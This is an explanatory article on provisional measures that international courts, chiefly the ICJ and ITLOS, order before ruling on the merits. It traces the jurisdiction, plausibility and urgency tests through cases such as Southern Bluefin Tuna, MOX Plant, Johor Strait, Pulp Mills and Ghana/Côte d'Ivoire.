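# Provisional measures ordered by international tribunals under scientific uncertainty

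## What provisional measures are, and the five cases

Provisional measures are binding orders that an international court or tribunal makes before its final decision in a case. They are usually meant to protect the rights in dispute. In disputes about the sea, a court can also use them to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. Typically the judges require a state to stop, limit or change some activity while the case goes on, or to give the other side information about it. Lawyers also call them interim measures or interim orders, and the nearest equivalent in a national court is the interim injunction.

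A tribunal orders provisional measures before it decides who is right in law, a question lawyers call the merits. It decides the merits at the end of the case, and a state that wins provisional measures may still lose. The judges therefore act on partial evidence, against a government that may turn out to have done nothing unlawful.

### Why courts do not simply wait

Cases between states are slow because each government files long written pleadings, and the judges hear oral argument and then deliberate for months. In their maritime boundary dispute, Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire received an interim order on 25 April 2015 and a judgment on 23 September 2017 (*Dispute Concerning Delimitation of the Maritime Boundary between Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire*, 2024). Argentina sued Uruguay in May 2006 over two pulp mills on the river that forms their border. By the time the judgment came in April 2010, one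 of the mills had been running for more than two years.

Before the final judgment, a fishing fleet can push a stock below the level from which it recovers, and an oil company can permanently alter the seabed by drilling. The judgment can declare a breach or award money, but it cannot restore the seabed. The International Court of Justice gave the classic statement of why provisional measures exist in 1972, in a dispute over Icelandic fishing limits. It said that the power to order them exists to preserve the parties' rights until the decision, and presupposes that nobody should cause irreparable prejudice to those rights in the meantime. Irreparable prejudice means damage to a right that the final judgment could not remedy.

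Provisional measures can also harm the state they restrain. English courts normally make a party who wants an interim injunction promise to compensate the other side if the injunction proves unjustified. International courts have no such routine practice, so a state that stops work for two years and then wins may not be compensated for the delay. Judges do consider this harm. When Côte d'Ivoire asked for all of Ghana's oil activity in the disputed area to stop, the judges concluded that a full suspension would place an "undue burden" on Ghana and could itself harm the marine environment, according to a press release (ITLOS, 2015).

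Because the power to order provisional measures is strong and the evidence thin, judges apply a few conditions before using it. They check that the court deciding the merits would probably have jurisdiction to do so (prima facie jurisdiction). In recent years the ICJ has also asked whether the rights the applicant wants protected could well exist (plausible rights). The case must also be urgent, meaning there is a real risk that the harm will occur before the final decision.

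### The courts

An international court has authority over a state only if that state has consented in some form, often years earlier and in a treaty on a different subject from the eventual dispute.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), in The Hague, is the principal judicial organ of the United Nations. It has fifteen judges and can hear any kind of legal dispute between states if both have accepted its jurisdiction. Many states have not accepted that jurisdiction in general terms, so applicants usually rely on a clause in a particular treaty.

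The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) is a permanent court of 21 judges in Hamburg. It was created by the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), the general treaty on fishing, navigation, seabed resources and marine pollution. Unlike most large treaties, UNCLOS commits its members to compulsory dispute settlement when they join, with some exceptions. If talks fail, either side can take a dispute about the convention to a court or tribunal whose decision binds both. *The Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases* describes four possible forums: the ICJ, ITLOS, and two kinds of arbitral tribunal, one of them for technical subjects such as fisheries.

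States can declare in advance which forum they prefer, but many never do. If the two sides have not chosen the same forum, the dispute goes by default to an arbitral tribunal under Annex VII of the convention. Australia, New Zealand and Japan had not chosen a forum, so their 1999 dispute over tuna went to an Annex VII tribunal.

An Annex VII tribunal normally has five arbitrators and is formed for a single dispute, so the parties must first appoint its members, which can take months. Ireland began arbitration against the United Kingdom over a nuclear fuel plant on 25 October 2001, and at the start of December ITLOS did not expect the arbitrators to be in place until early February 2002 (ITLOS, *Order in the MOX Plant Case*, 2001). UNCLOS therefore allows ITLOS to order provisional measures in the meantime.

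### The two legal powers

The ICJ's power to issue provisional measures comes from article 41 of its Statute, the treaty that governs the court. Under article 41 the court may "indicate", if it considers that circumstances so require, any provisional measures that ought to be taken to preserve the respective rights of either party. The article mentions no other purpose. *Expanding the Competence to Issue Provisional Measures* traces the wording back through the Statute of the ICJ's predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice, to the Bryan Treaties of 1914, which set up commissions for settling disputes.

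Article 290(1) of UNCLOS allows the court or tribunal that will hear the merits to prescribe provisional measures either to preserve the parties' rights or to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. The environmental ground has no counterpart in the ICJ Statute. It allows a state to rely on damage to the sea itself, and not only on damage to something that belongs to the state. Fishing can fall under this ground as well as pollution, since in the *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases* (1999) ITLOS treated the conservation of the sea's living resources as part of protecting the marine environment. Under UNCLOS, judges may prescribe measures only if a party requests them, whereas the ICJ may also act on its own initiative.

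Paragraph 5 covers the period before an arbitral tribunal exists. A state that has begun arbitration can request provisional measures, and the two sides then have two weeks to agree on a court to consider the request. If they do not agree, the applicant can go to ITLOS. Australia and New Zealand notified Japan of their claims on 15 July 1999 and filed in Hamburg on 30 July, as soon as the two weeks had run out. ITLOS must then decide whether the future arbitral tribunal would, on a first look, have jurisdiction, and whether the situation is urgent enough to justify measures before the arbitrators can take over. Once the arbitral tribunal exists, it may modify, revoke or affirm the measures ITLOS ordered.

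The judges who make the interim order are therefore often not the ones who will decide the case. They are predicting what other people will decide about jurisdiction, and those people may disagree. Their order can still remain in force after the arbitrators take office. In 2003 Singapore objected that the arbitrators in its dispute with Malaysia would be in place by 9 October, one day after ITLOS was due to rule. The judges replied, in ITLOS's *Order in the Case Concerning Land Reclamation by Singapore* (2003), that nothing in article 290 confined their measures to the period before the arbitrators took office.

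In December 2014 Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire agreed to move their boundary dispute from an Annex VII tribunal to a special chamber of ITLOS, a small panel whose members the parties help choose. Because the chamber would decide the merits itself, Côte d'Ivoire's request for provisional measures came under paragraph 1 instead.

### Whether the measures bind, and whether the judges must grant what a party asks for

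The text of UNCLOS makes provisional measures binding. Article 290(6) requires the parties to comply with them promptly, and the drafters chose the verb "prescribe". ITLOS also requires the parties to report on their compliance. In the tuna dispute, it gave the three governments about six weeks to file their first reports.

For most of the ICJ's history, it was unclear whether its provisional measures were binding. Its Statute uses the softer verb "indicate", which *Provisional Measures by the ICJ* (2002) calls a "rather weak notion", and then refers to measures "suggested". Some lawyers read this as advice that a state could lawfully decline. The court long avoided stating a view, and states often disregarded its orders. *Thou Shalt not Violate Provisional Measures* (2001) lists examples from 1951, 1972, 1979 and 1993.

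The LaGrand case concerned Karl and Walter LaGrand, German brothers sentenced to death in Arizona. After their arrest, the American authorities had not told them that they could ask the German consulate for help. In March 1999 the ICJ ordered the United States to do everything it could to keep Walter LaGrand alive until the court's final decision, but Arizona executed him the same day. In its judgment of 27 June 2001, the court found "for the first time in its history" that orders indicating provisional measures are legally binding (International Court of Justice, *The Court finds that the United States has breached its obligations*, 2001).

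The French and English texts of article 41 differ somewhat in meaning, so the judges turned to the purpose of the Statute, which is to let the court settle disputes by binding decisions. If a party could lawfully destroy the subject of the case before the judges decided it, their decision would be worth little. LaGrand made disobedience a breach of international law in its own right, but it did not give the court any means of forcing a state to obey.

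Judges may also order measures other than those a party requests. ITLOS may, under its Rules, prescribe measures "different in whole or in part from those requested", and the ICJ's Rules contain a similar provision. The ICJ can even order the parties not to aggravate their dispute when neither has asked it to. *The ICJ and Provisional Measures to Prevent the Aggravation of a Dispute* examines this power.

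A tribunal can order measures that differ from those requested. Australia and New Zealand wanted limits on Japan's catch, but the tribunal limited the catches of all three states. Ireland failed to stop the British plant but obtained an order for cooperation, which it had not requested in those terms. An applicant that asks for a complete halt may therefore receive a much milder order, and may find that the order binds it too.

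### Scientific uncertainty

In many environmental disputes the parties' experts disagree about how large or how likely a harm will be, and the judges must act before anyone can settle the question. The disagreement is usually narrower than it first looks. In the tuna dispute all three governments accepted that the stock of southern bluefin tuna was severely depleted and at its lowest level in history. They disagreed about the effect of Japan's experimental fishing programme, in which its boats caught extra tuna to collect data. Japan said the programme posed no further threat to the stock and was needed to estimate the stock's recovery more reliably. Australia and New Zealand said the extra catch could endanger the stock's existence. Eminent scientists held "diametrically opposed opinions" on several critical issues, according to an endnote in *International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea*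 (1999).

Part of the difficulty is that tribunals must decide quickly. ITLOS heard the tuna arguments over three days in August 1999 and issued its order a week later. Australia and New Zealand called the only expert witness, the British fisheries scientist John Beddington, and Japan's counsel cross-examined him. A longer hearing would not necessarily have helped, because sometimes nobody has the answer yet. In the dispute between Malaysia and Singapore, ITLOS gave a group of independent experts up to a year to determine how the land reclamation was affecting the strait.

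Japan argued that the judges should not hear the tuna case because the dispute was scientific rather than legal. ITLOS replied that the parties also disagreed on points of law. A scientific disagreement therefore does not prevent judges from hearing a case if a legal duty is also in dispute. Here, the duty was for states to cooperate in conserving fish that migrate across the oceans.

The judges must choose who should bear the risk of error. If they refuse an order and the danger is real, the damage may be permanent. If they grant one and the danger is not real, the order burdens the respondent needlessly. Australia and New Zealand asked the tribunal to apply the precautionary principle, the rule that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against a serious threat. The tribunal admitted that it could not "conclusively assess the scientific evidence" and ordered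 measures anyway, but justified them by calling on the parties to act with "prudence and caution". It used those words again in 2001 and 2003. Uncertainty does not always favour the applicant. In 2006 the ICJ refused Argentina's request because Argentina had not shown an imminent threat of irreparable damage.

### The five cases

In each of the five cases, the applicant wanted the other state to halt an activity, in whole or in part. Before going to court, Malaysia demanded in a diplomatic note that Singapore postpone its works, especially around the island of Pulau Tekong. Judge Rao (2003) quoted the note in his separate opinion in *Land Reclamation in and around the Straits of Johor*. Down To Earth's *Knotty issue* reported that the tribunal rejected Malaysia's request for a complete suspension. Côte d'Ivoire asked for a stop to all current oil operations and to new permits (ITLOS, 2015),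 and it obtained a ban on new drilling. Only the tuna applicants got something close to the halt they requested.

| Case, court and date of order | Parties | Activity | Main request | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern bluefin tuna, ITLOS, August 1999 | Australia and New Zealand against Japan | Japan's experimental fishing on top of its quota | End the experimental fishing and cut Japan's catch | Catch limits for all three states, with experimental catches counting towards them |
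| MOX plant, ITLOS, December 2001 | Ireland against the United Kingdom | Opening of a nuclear fuel plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea | Suspend the plant's authorisation and the related radioactive shipments | No suspension; both states to consult, share information and monitor risks |
| Land reclamation in the Johor Strait, ITLOS, October 2003 | Malaysia against Singapore | Singapore's reclamation works in and around the strait | Suspend the works and share information | Joint expert study within a year; Singapore not to cause irreparable prejudice or serious harm |
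| Pulp mills, ICJ, July 2006 | Argentina against Uruguay | Two pulp mills on the River Uruguay | Suspend the permits and the building works | No measures |
| Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire, ITLOS special chamber, April 2015 | Côte d'Ivoire against Ghana | Ghana's offshore oil operations in the disputed area | Suspend all exploration and exploitation; grant no new permits | No new drilling; existing operations may continue |

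## Getting a case before a tribunal within weeks

States accept compulsory dispute settlement when they join UNCLOS, so an applicant under that convention can go from first notice to a binding order in about six weeks. At the ICJ, an applicant can file at any time, but only if the other state has accepted the court's jurisdiction in a treaty or declaration.

### The steps under UNCLOS

The applicant begins by sending the other state a written notification of its claim. In their notifications to Japan, Australia and New Zealand listed the articles of UNCLOS they thought Japan had breached and the final orders they wanted from the arbitrators, including a ban on further experimental fishing without their agreement.

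The two-week wait in article 290(5) runs from the date the applicant requests provisional measures, not from the date of the claim. A well-advised applicant therefore puts the request and the claim in the same document, as Australia and New Zealand did. They asked Japan either to accept the measures or to agree that ITLOS should consider them at once. They said they would apply to ITLOS without further notice if Japan did neither within two weeks. The respondent can use the two weeks to settle or to propose another court, but not to block the request.

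New Zealand faxed its request to Hamburg at 8.38 on the morning of 30 July, and Australia's followed that afternoon. The ITLOS order records a tight timetable. On 3 August the president set the hearing for 18 August. Japan had until 9 August, ten days after the requests arrived, to file its written response. The judges began deliberating before the hearing opened and gave the parties a list of points to address. On the last day of the hearing they asked further questions and received written answers within hours.

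A respondent can also ask for measures. Japan argued that ITLOS had no authority to act, but asked the judges, if they disagreed, to order Australia and New Zealand to resume negotiations for six months. Any issues still unresolved would then go to a panel of independent scientists.

Côte d'Ivoire did not have to wait two weeks, because the special chamber for its case was already in place when it requested provisional measures. The chamber was completed on 12 January 2015, and Côte d'Ivoire made its request on 27 February (Bankes, *ITLOS Special Chamber Prescribes Provisional Measures*).

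### The ICJ route and the time each case took

The ICJ has no waiting period. Argentina filed its case against Uruguay on 4 May 2006 and asked for provisional measures the same day, according to the summary of the ICJ's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2006). Argentina could go to the ICJ because the 1975 Statute of the River Uruguay, the two countries' treaty on the use of the river, lets either of them take disputes about the treaty there. The clause covers only those disputes, so Argentina had to present its complaint about the mills as a breach of the treaty.

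A request for provisional measures fails, however urgent it is, if the tribunal appears to lack jurisdiction. In April 1999 Yugoslavia sued ten NATO countries over the bombing of its territory and asked the ICJ to order an immediate halt. Five weeks later the court refused measures in all ten cases because it found no apparent basis for jurisdiction, and it removed the cases against the United States and Spain from its list.

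The table gives the main dates in the five cases. The last column counts the days from the request for measures to the order.

| Case | Claim begun | Request filed | Hearing | Order | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern bluefin tuna (ITLOS) | 15 July 1999 | 30 July 1999 | 18–20 August | 27 August 1999 | 28 |
| MOX plant (ITLOS) | 25 October 2001 | 9 November 2001 | 19–20 November | 3 December 2001 | 24 |
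| Johor Strait (ITLOS) | 4 July 2003 | 5 September 2003 | 25–27 September | 8 October 2003 | 33 |
| Pulp mills (ICJ) | 4 May 2006 | 4 May 2006 | 8–9 June | 13 July 2006 | 70 |
| Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire (ITLOS special chamber) | Special agreement, 3 December 2014 | 27 February 2015 | 29–30 March | 25 April 2015 | 57 |

The three requests under article 290(5) were the quickest, at 24 to 33 days. Five cases are too few to show that one court is faster than another, and the ICJ has sometimes moved much faster than it did on Argentina's request. It made its LaGrand order without a hearing, about a day after Germany asked. In 2022 it decided Ukraine's request against Russia in less than three weeks.

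The applicant's own pace also matters. Ireland applied to ITLOS as soon as the two-week period ended and had its order 39 days after starting arbitration. Malaysia applied nine weeks after starting arbitration against Singapore and had its order after 96 days.

### Jurisdiction at first look

Judges can work this fast partly because they assess jurisdiction only provisionally at this stage. To order measures under article 290(5), ITLOS must consider that "prima facie the tribunal which is to be constituted would have jurisdiction". In the tuna case, it found that the articles Australia and New Zealand relied on "appear to afford a basis" on which the arbitrators' jurisdiction "might be founded". The ICJ uses nearly the same formula.

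In his separate opinion on the MOX plant, Anderson (2001), the British judge at ITLOS, traced the test to Hersch Lauterpacht, who sat on the ICJ in the 1950s. Lauterpacht looked for an instrument that on its face gives the court jurisdiction and contains no reservation "obviously excluding" it. The applicant must therefore satisfy the court on both the grant of jurisdiction and the exceptions to it. Most of the argument in the ITLOS cases was about the exceptions.

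Japan objected that the dispute was scientific, that it arose under a different treaty, that this treaty had its own procedure for disputes, and that the applicants had given up on negotiation too soon.

ITLOS rejected the objection that the dispute was scientific rather than legal, because the parties also disagreed on the law. It cited a 1924 judgment that defined a dispute as a disagreement on a point of law or fact.

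Japan's more serious objection was that the dispute concerned another treaty and had nothing to do with UNCLOS. In 1993 the three countries had concluded a Convention for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna, whose commission set their national catch limits. The judges replied that UNCLOS itself obliges states to cooperate over highly migratory species, that its list of those species includes southern bluefin tuna, and that a state's conduct in the 1993 commission is evidence of whether it is cooperating. They held that the 1993 convention neither displaced UNCLOS nor kept the applicants from using its compulsory procedures. They also held that a state need not keep negotiating once it concludes that the possibilities of settlement are exhausted.

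The judges dealt with all of this in 21 numbered paragraphs of one sentence each, several of which only record one side's arguments. They gave hardly any reasons for finding that the 1993 convention did not rule out the UNCLOS procedures, although Japan had argued that point more than any other.

The United Kingdom's objection in the MOX case also concerned an overlap between treaties. Under article 282 of UNCLOS, if the parties have agreed elsewhere to send disputes about UNCLOS to a procedure that ends in a binding decision, they must use that procedure. *Separate Opinion of Judge Wolfrum* summarizes the British argument that parts of Ireland's case belonged before other bodies, or were already there. These included an arbitral tribunal under the OSPAR Convention, a treaty on pollution in the North-East Atlantic, and the Court of Justice of the European Communities. The United Kingdom argued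 that both took precedence because they could give binding decisions.

ITLOS rejected this argument. It reasoned that the other procedures covered disputes about the other treaties, while Ireland was suing under UNCLOS. Rights in two treaties remain separate even when their wording is identical, and judges may interpret that wording differently because the treaties have different contexts and purposes. *Separate Opinion of Judge Treves* also concludes that an agreement to adjudicate disputes about another treaty does not trigger article 282, even if that treaty's provisions match those of UNCLOS.

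Anderson called the possible application of article 282 a complex question. That can count in the applicant's favour, because an exclusion that takes complex argument to establish is hardly obvious. But Lauterpacht himself had counted a reservation against jurisdiction even though he believed it was invalid, because the court had not yet ruled that it was. A judge who followed him strictly could have treated article 282 the same way and sent Ireland to another forum.

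Article 283 requires states in a dispute to exchange views promptly about how to settle it, and Singapore argued that Malaysia had gone to arbitration without doing so. Malaysia pointed to its repeated diplomatic notes asking for a meeting of senior officials. Singapore had said that a meeting would be useful only if Malaysia produced new facts or arguments. ITLOS held that the duty to exchange views binds both sides equally and that Malaysia could stop once it concluded that further exchanges would not produce results.

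Singapore also argued that the talks the two governments held in August 2003 should finish before any court intervened. But Malaysia had started the arbitration in July, and the governments had agreed that the talks would not affect Malaysia's right to continue it or to ask for provisional measures. If ITLOS had accepted Singapore's argument, a respondent could have delayed any request by offering a meeting.

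### Plausible rights

A court can have jurisdiction over a case even if the right the applicant wants protected does not exist. For decades the ICJ did not clearly require its judges to check whether the right existed before ordering provisional measures. This mattered in the pulp mills case, where the two states disputed the right itself. Argentina claimed that Uruguay could neither authorise the mills nor let building begin until both states had agreed. Uruguay denied that the river treaty gave Argentina any such veto. In a separate opinion to the ICJ (2006) order, Judge Mohamed Bennouna asked whether the court should have used the case to consider if it must sometimes make a preliminary check of whether the right exists. He noted that judges and scholars were still divided on the question.

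The French judge Ronny Abraham gave an answer in the same case, in *Separate opinion of Judge Abraham*. He wrote that the question remained "quite abstruse" and credited Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen with a similar view in a 1991 case about a Danish bridge. Starting from LaGrand, he argued that because provisional measures are binding, a court that grants them takes away some of a state's freedom to act as it chooses within the law. He thought a court should not do that to protect a right that may not exist. Abraham therefore wanted what the ICJ headnote to his opinion calls "some minimum review" of the right. He borrowed the standard from other courts, where lawyers call it *fumus boni juris*, roughly the appearance of a good legal case.

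The ICJ adopted the idea in 2009, in Belgium's case against Senegal over the prosecution of Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad. The judges said they would order measures only if the rights claimed were at least plausible. ITLOS followed six years later in Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire, which the *Introductory Note* to a collection of international decisions describes as the tribunal's first acceptance of the test. Abraham was one of the five members of the chamber that heard the case.

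The chamber said it did not need to consider the competing claims to the disputed area. Côte d'Ivoire had to show only that the rights it claimed there were plausible, and the judges found that it had presented enough material to do so. Thomas Mensah, the member Ghana had chosen, agreed. In his opinion, reprinted by the Ghanaian news site Graphic Online, he doubted that the claim had "serious prospects of success on the merits" but accepted that plausibility was the only test at that stage. He also insisted, in the text published by ITLOS (2015), that the measures must protect the rights of both parties.

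Critics' first objection is that nobody knows how strict the plausibility standard is. In a separate opinion, one ICJ judge saw an "urgent need" to define it more precisely, because "plausible" and "plausibility" are not terms of art and their ordinary meaning gives little guidance.

They also say that the test makes judges consider the merits early, though how much depends on the type of right. Côte d'Ivoire claimed a piece of seabed, and a judge can decide from maps and legal argument whether such a claim is arguable. When the right is beyond doubt in law and the dispute is over whether the respondent is violating it, judges are drawn into asking whether a violation is plausible, which takes evidence. The international law blog Völkerrechtsblog recounts that when the Gambia accused Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya, the ICJ considered the "pattern of conduct" described in reports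 by a United Nations fact-finding mission before it found the Gambia's rights plausible. In 2017 the court refused Ukraine some of the measures it wanted against Russia because Ukraine had not produced enough evidence that the people funding armed groups in eastern Ukraine had the intention or knowledge that the treaty on terrorist financing requires, although a state of mind is normally proved at trial.

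Environmental cases can raise the same difficulty. Few states would deny that they must not seriously pollute a neighbour's waters. But if judges demand plausible evidence that pollution will occur, they have to consider the scientific dispute at this stage, before they reach the separate question of urgent harm.

### What a low threshold buys, and what it risks

A low threshold for jurisdiction lets a tribunal issue an order while there is still something to protect. Each of the treaty arguments in the tuna and MOX cases could have taken a court a year or more to decide, and a respondent with a construction schedule has good reason to raise as many of them as it can. Because the tribunal gives these arguments only a preliminary review before ordering measures, the respondent loses most of the benefit of delay.

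Moving this quickly disadvantages respondents who turn out to be right about jurisdiction. In 2000 the arbitrators in the tuna dispute found that they had no jurisdiction. By then Japan had spent almost a year under binding catch limits, ordered by judges who had given its main objection a few sentences. The MOX arbitrators suspended their hearings because they doubted their jurisdiction, Nuclear Engineering International reported. If governments come to expect binding orders before jurisdiction is settled, some may hesitate to join treaties with compulsory dispute settlement, although the five cases give no direct evidence of this.

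The plausible rights test reduces one part of this risk by screening out claims with no legal basis. It does not help a state in Japan's position, because Japan objected that the case belonged in another forum. A higher standard for jurisdiction would help such a state, but the judges would need longer to decide, and the applicant would bear the harm in the meantime.

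## Showing urgent harm, including serious harm to the marine environment

Once an applicant has shown prima facie jurisdiction and plausible rights, it must show what harm could occur if the tribunal does not act. Under UNCLOS, this can be irreparable prejudice to the applicant's own rights or serious harm to the marine environment. In either case, the applicant must also show that the harm is too imminent for the tribunal to wait.

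### Harm to a right

Judges usually treat harm as reparable if money could make up for it after the final judgment. Lost income is therefore a weak basis for a request, as is an intrusion that leaves no physical trace. In 1976 the ICJ refused to stop a Turkish ship from surveying seabed that Greece claimed, partly because the survey was temporary and did not physically damage the seabed. In 2015, by contrast, the ITLOS special chamber accepted that no payment could restore the seabed off Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire once Ghana had drilled it.

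The harm need not be physical. Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) explores the deep seabed for metal-bearing nodules under a contract with the International Seabed Authority, the body that controls mining beyond national waters. In 2026 the Authority was investigating whether NORI might be breaking its obligations. NORI complained that the Authority had not explained the basis of the inquiry and asked the judges to suspend it. The Authority replied that any loss would be lost revenue, which money could compensate for.

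In ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), an eleven-member chamber held that the loss of a chance to take part in a decision ordinarily cannot be repaired once the decision has been made. It did not suspend the inquiry, but it unanimously ordered the Authority to follow due process and to explain its procedures and questions to NORI.

### Harm to the sea itself

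The ground of serious harm to the marine environment protects the sea itself, so it can cover damage to the high seas, where no state is sovereign, or to a species that crosses several countries' waters.

At the ICJ, damage to nature can justify provisional measures only if it also harms a right of the applicant. Costa Rica obtained measures in 2011 over a wetland where Nicaragua had been cutting a channel, because it had a plausible claim to own the wetland. The court let Costa Rica send environmental staff there to prevent irreparable prejudice to the wetland, and two years later it ordered Nicaragua to fill in a trench. The wetland received much the same protection as it might have under UNCLOS, but a state without a claim to the territory would have found it much harder to request that protection.

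Although Article 290 does not mention fish, ITLOS treated the conservation of living resources as part of protecting the marine environment in the tuna case. It then called for measures to prevent "serious harm to the stock", replacing the marine environment with the tuna stock in the test. The judges found that measures were needed both to preserve the parties' rights and to avert further deterioration of the stock, but did not say whether either ground would have been enough alone.

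Laing, a member of the majority, accepted in *Separate Opinion of Judge Laing* that UNCLOS implies that living resources are part of the marine environment. But he thought the tribunal should be careful about basing measures for a fish stock on the environmental ground, because scientists might disagree about whether the stock was in danger. He wanted the rights ground to remain the "main engine".

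That advice has a practical advantage. Australia and New Zealand claimed that Japan owed them a duty to cooperate over the tuna, and judges can find a threat to that duty in Japan's conduct without settling how the extra catch affected the stock. But a state with no fishery of its own would have little to rely on. A 1995 agreement on fish stocks that straddle or migrate across maritime boundaries had already addressed this point for some species. Laing notes that it allows provisional measures "to prevent damage to the stocks in question", without requiring that the damage be serious or the case urgent.

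### How bad the harm must be, and whether it must be permanent

UNCLOS does not define "serious". The closest definition is in the International Seabed Authority's exploration regulations, which treat serious harm as a "significant adverse change" in the marine environment, judged by the Authority's rules and recognised international standards. Those regulations govern seabed mining and do not bind a court applying article 290.

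In the tuna case the judges relied on the condition of the stock, which all three governments agreed was a cause for serious biological concern. They did not estimate how much Japan's experimental catch would add to any further decline, and they noted that catches by countries outside the 1993 tuna convention had also risen considerably. Judge Tullio Treves thought even a modest extra catch could count as serious harm, because each step in the stock's decline contributes to a collapse. On that reasoning, an applicant does not have to prove that the activity would be disastrous by itself. The reasoning is hard to limit, though, since almost any catch from a depleted stock is such a step.

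Laing argued that the harm need not be irreparable either. He called irreparability a "grave standard", unsuited to the wide range of disputes that come to ITLOS. Article 290 lets judges prescribe the measures they consider "appropriate under the circumstances", and he took appropriateness to be the test. He also pointed out that several UNCLOS provisions take account of serious, significant, substantial or major harm without requiring it to be irreparable. He suggested that factors such as the seriousness of the threat, the special value of the right, and whether money could repair the wrong should guide the judges' discretion.

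ITLOS has not followed him on rights. Since 2010 it has regularly required a risk of irreparable prejudice, as the ICJ does. On the environment, his reading fits the text better, and the later orders do not contradict it. In 2003 ITLOS directed Singapore to avoid causing "irreparable prejudice to the rights of Malaysia or serious harm to the marine environment", treating these as separate standards. A state can therefore argue that damage to a fishery or a strait is serious even if the area would recover naturally in twenty years.

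### Urgency and its window

An activity can threaten grave harm and still not be urgent. How soon the harm must come depends on who will decide the merits.

If the court hearing the request will also decide the case, it assesses urgency over the period until its final judgment, which may be years away. If ITLOS is acting for an arbitral tribunal that has not yet been formed, the period is shorter. In the MOX case, ITLOS asked whether conduct that would prejudice a party's rights or seriously harm the marine environment was likely before the arbitrators were in place. Ireland therefore had to show that such conduct was likely within about two months. The judges found no urgency that required the suspension Ireland wanted. Harm from radioactive discharges that build up in seawater over decades is very hard to show within such a short period, however dangerous the discharges may eventually be.

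Two years later, ITLOS lengthened the period over which it assessed urgency. Although the arbitrators for Malaysia and Singapore were about to take office, the judges considered the whole period until those arbitrators could themselves rule on the measures. This adds months, because a new tribunal must first adopt rules, receive a request and hear both sides.

Laing had proposed a more generous approach in 1999. He agreed with Australia's counsel that the activity must be imminent, but the damage need not be. A stock might survive this season's fishing and still disappear later because of it. Treves reasoned similarly. He thought the stock was unlikely to collapse within the next few months, but that halting the trend towards collapse was urgent.

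In the tuna case, Japan had promised to end its 1999 experimental fishing by 31 August, four days after the order, but ITLOS noted that Japan had promised nothing about the programmes planned for 2000 and 2001. If the judges had looked only for damage within a few weeks, they would have had little reason to act.

Laing did not think urgency was a formal requirement in every case. Paragraph 1 of article 290, which applies when the court will decide the merits itself, does not mention urgency. ITLOS has since treated urgency as a requirement under paragraph 1 as well. In the NORI case, it held that it may prescribe measures under that paragraph "if the urgency of the situation so requires", words that appear only in paragraph 5.

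### From "cannot be excluded" to "a real and imminent risk"

Judges have described the necessary degree of risk in very different ways. The ICJ applied a low threshold in 1973, when Australia asked it to stop French atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. France denied that the fallout was dangerous. The court ordered France to avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australia, because the information before it did not exclude the possibility of irreparable damage.

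ITLOS first used the stricter wording in the case of the *M/V Louisa*, a ship flying the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. Spain had detained the ship in port in 2006 during a criminal investigation involving suspected looting of underwater heritage. In 2010 Saint Vincent asked ITLOS to order its release. ITLOS refused on 23 December because it did not find "a real and imminent risk" of irreparable prejudice to the parties' rights. The ICJ had used the same phrase in 2009, in Belgium's case against Senegal.

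Saint Vincent also argued that the ageing ship threatened the harbour environment. Spain answered that the port authorities were monitoring the fuel on board and had a plan for accidents. The judges recorded these assurances and ordered no provisional measures, without saying what degree of environmental risk would have justified them.

| Case | How the judges described the risk | Result |
|---|---|---|
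| Nuclear tests, ICJ, 1973 | Information did not exclude the possibility of irreparable damage | Measures |
| Southern bluefin tuna, 1999 | Science not conclusively assessed; urgent to avert further deterioration of the stock | Catch limits |
| MOX plant, 2001 | Harm likely before the arbitrators were in place | Suspension refused; cooperation ordered |
| Johor Strait, 2003 | "Cannot be excluded" that the works may harm the marine environment | Joint study; limits on how Singapore may build |
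| *M/V Louisa*, 2010 | "Real and imminent risk" of irreparable prejudice | No measures |
| Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire, 2015 | Real and imminent risk of irreparable prejudice; imminent risk of serious environmental harm not sufficiently evidenced | No new drilling |
| NORI, 2026 | "Real and imminent risk" of irreparable prejudice | Due process and explanations ordered |

### Whether the test has hardened

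The wording of the test has become stricter. Scientific uncertainty is enough for an applicant who only has to show that harm cannot be excluded, but one who must show a real and imminent risk needs evidence, and loses if the judges cannot tell whether the risk exists. The ICJ applied a demanding standard in 2006, when it refused Argentina's request over the pulp mills, and again in December 2013. In the 2013 case, Nicaragua complained that sediment from a Costa Rican road was damaging the San Juan River, but the judges thought the evidence did not show enough sediment to matter in the near future.

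But comparing the phrases overstates the change, because they supported different measures. In the Johor case, "cannot be excluded" supported an expert study and a duty on Singapore to take care, but Malaysia did not get the suspension it had first demanded. In the same order, ITLOS rejected Malaysia's separate complaint about a piece of territorial sea because the evidence did not show urgency or a risk of irreversible damage. So the judges were already requiring more proof for one claim than for another in 2003. They plausibly accept weaker evidence when the order would place little burden on the respondent, though they have never said so.

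The newer formula also developed mostly in cases without a scientific dispute. When ITLOS stated the test in July 2026, it cited six of its earlier orders. Five concerned detained ships or people, and detention can be proved without scientific modelling. NORI met the test with letters and dates showing that its contract was due to expire on 22 July and that the Authority's organs were meeting that month.

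Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire is the exception, and the best evidence that the test has become stricter for environmental claims. Côte d'Ivoire alleged that Ghana's oil operations threatened the marine environment. The special chamber found that Côte d'Ivoire had not brought enough evidence of an imminent risk of serious harm, but it still called the risk a matter of great concern and told both states to act with prudence and caution. It banned new drilling because a well permanently changes the seabed it goes through, which no expert disputed. A state that can point only to a contested scientific risk now has a weaker case than it would have had in 1999, so a well-advised applicant will look for permanent, undisputed harm and use the contested science as support.

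The environmental ground came up again in 2026, in a dispute over the Sea Lion oil field north of the Falkland Islands, which Argentina claims and Britain governs. ITLOS's *Case Concerning Hydrocarbon Exploitation in the South-West Atlantic Ocean* (2026) records that Argentina began arbitration on 28 September and applied to ITLOS on 13 October. One of its four requests, listed in MercoPress' *Argentina asks the law of the sea tribunal to halt Sea Lion* (2026), was that Britain stop preventing Argentina from meeting its duty to protect the marine environment there. The request concerned who may protect the sea as much as damage to it.

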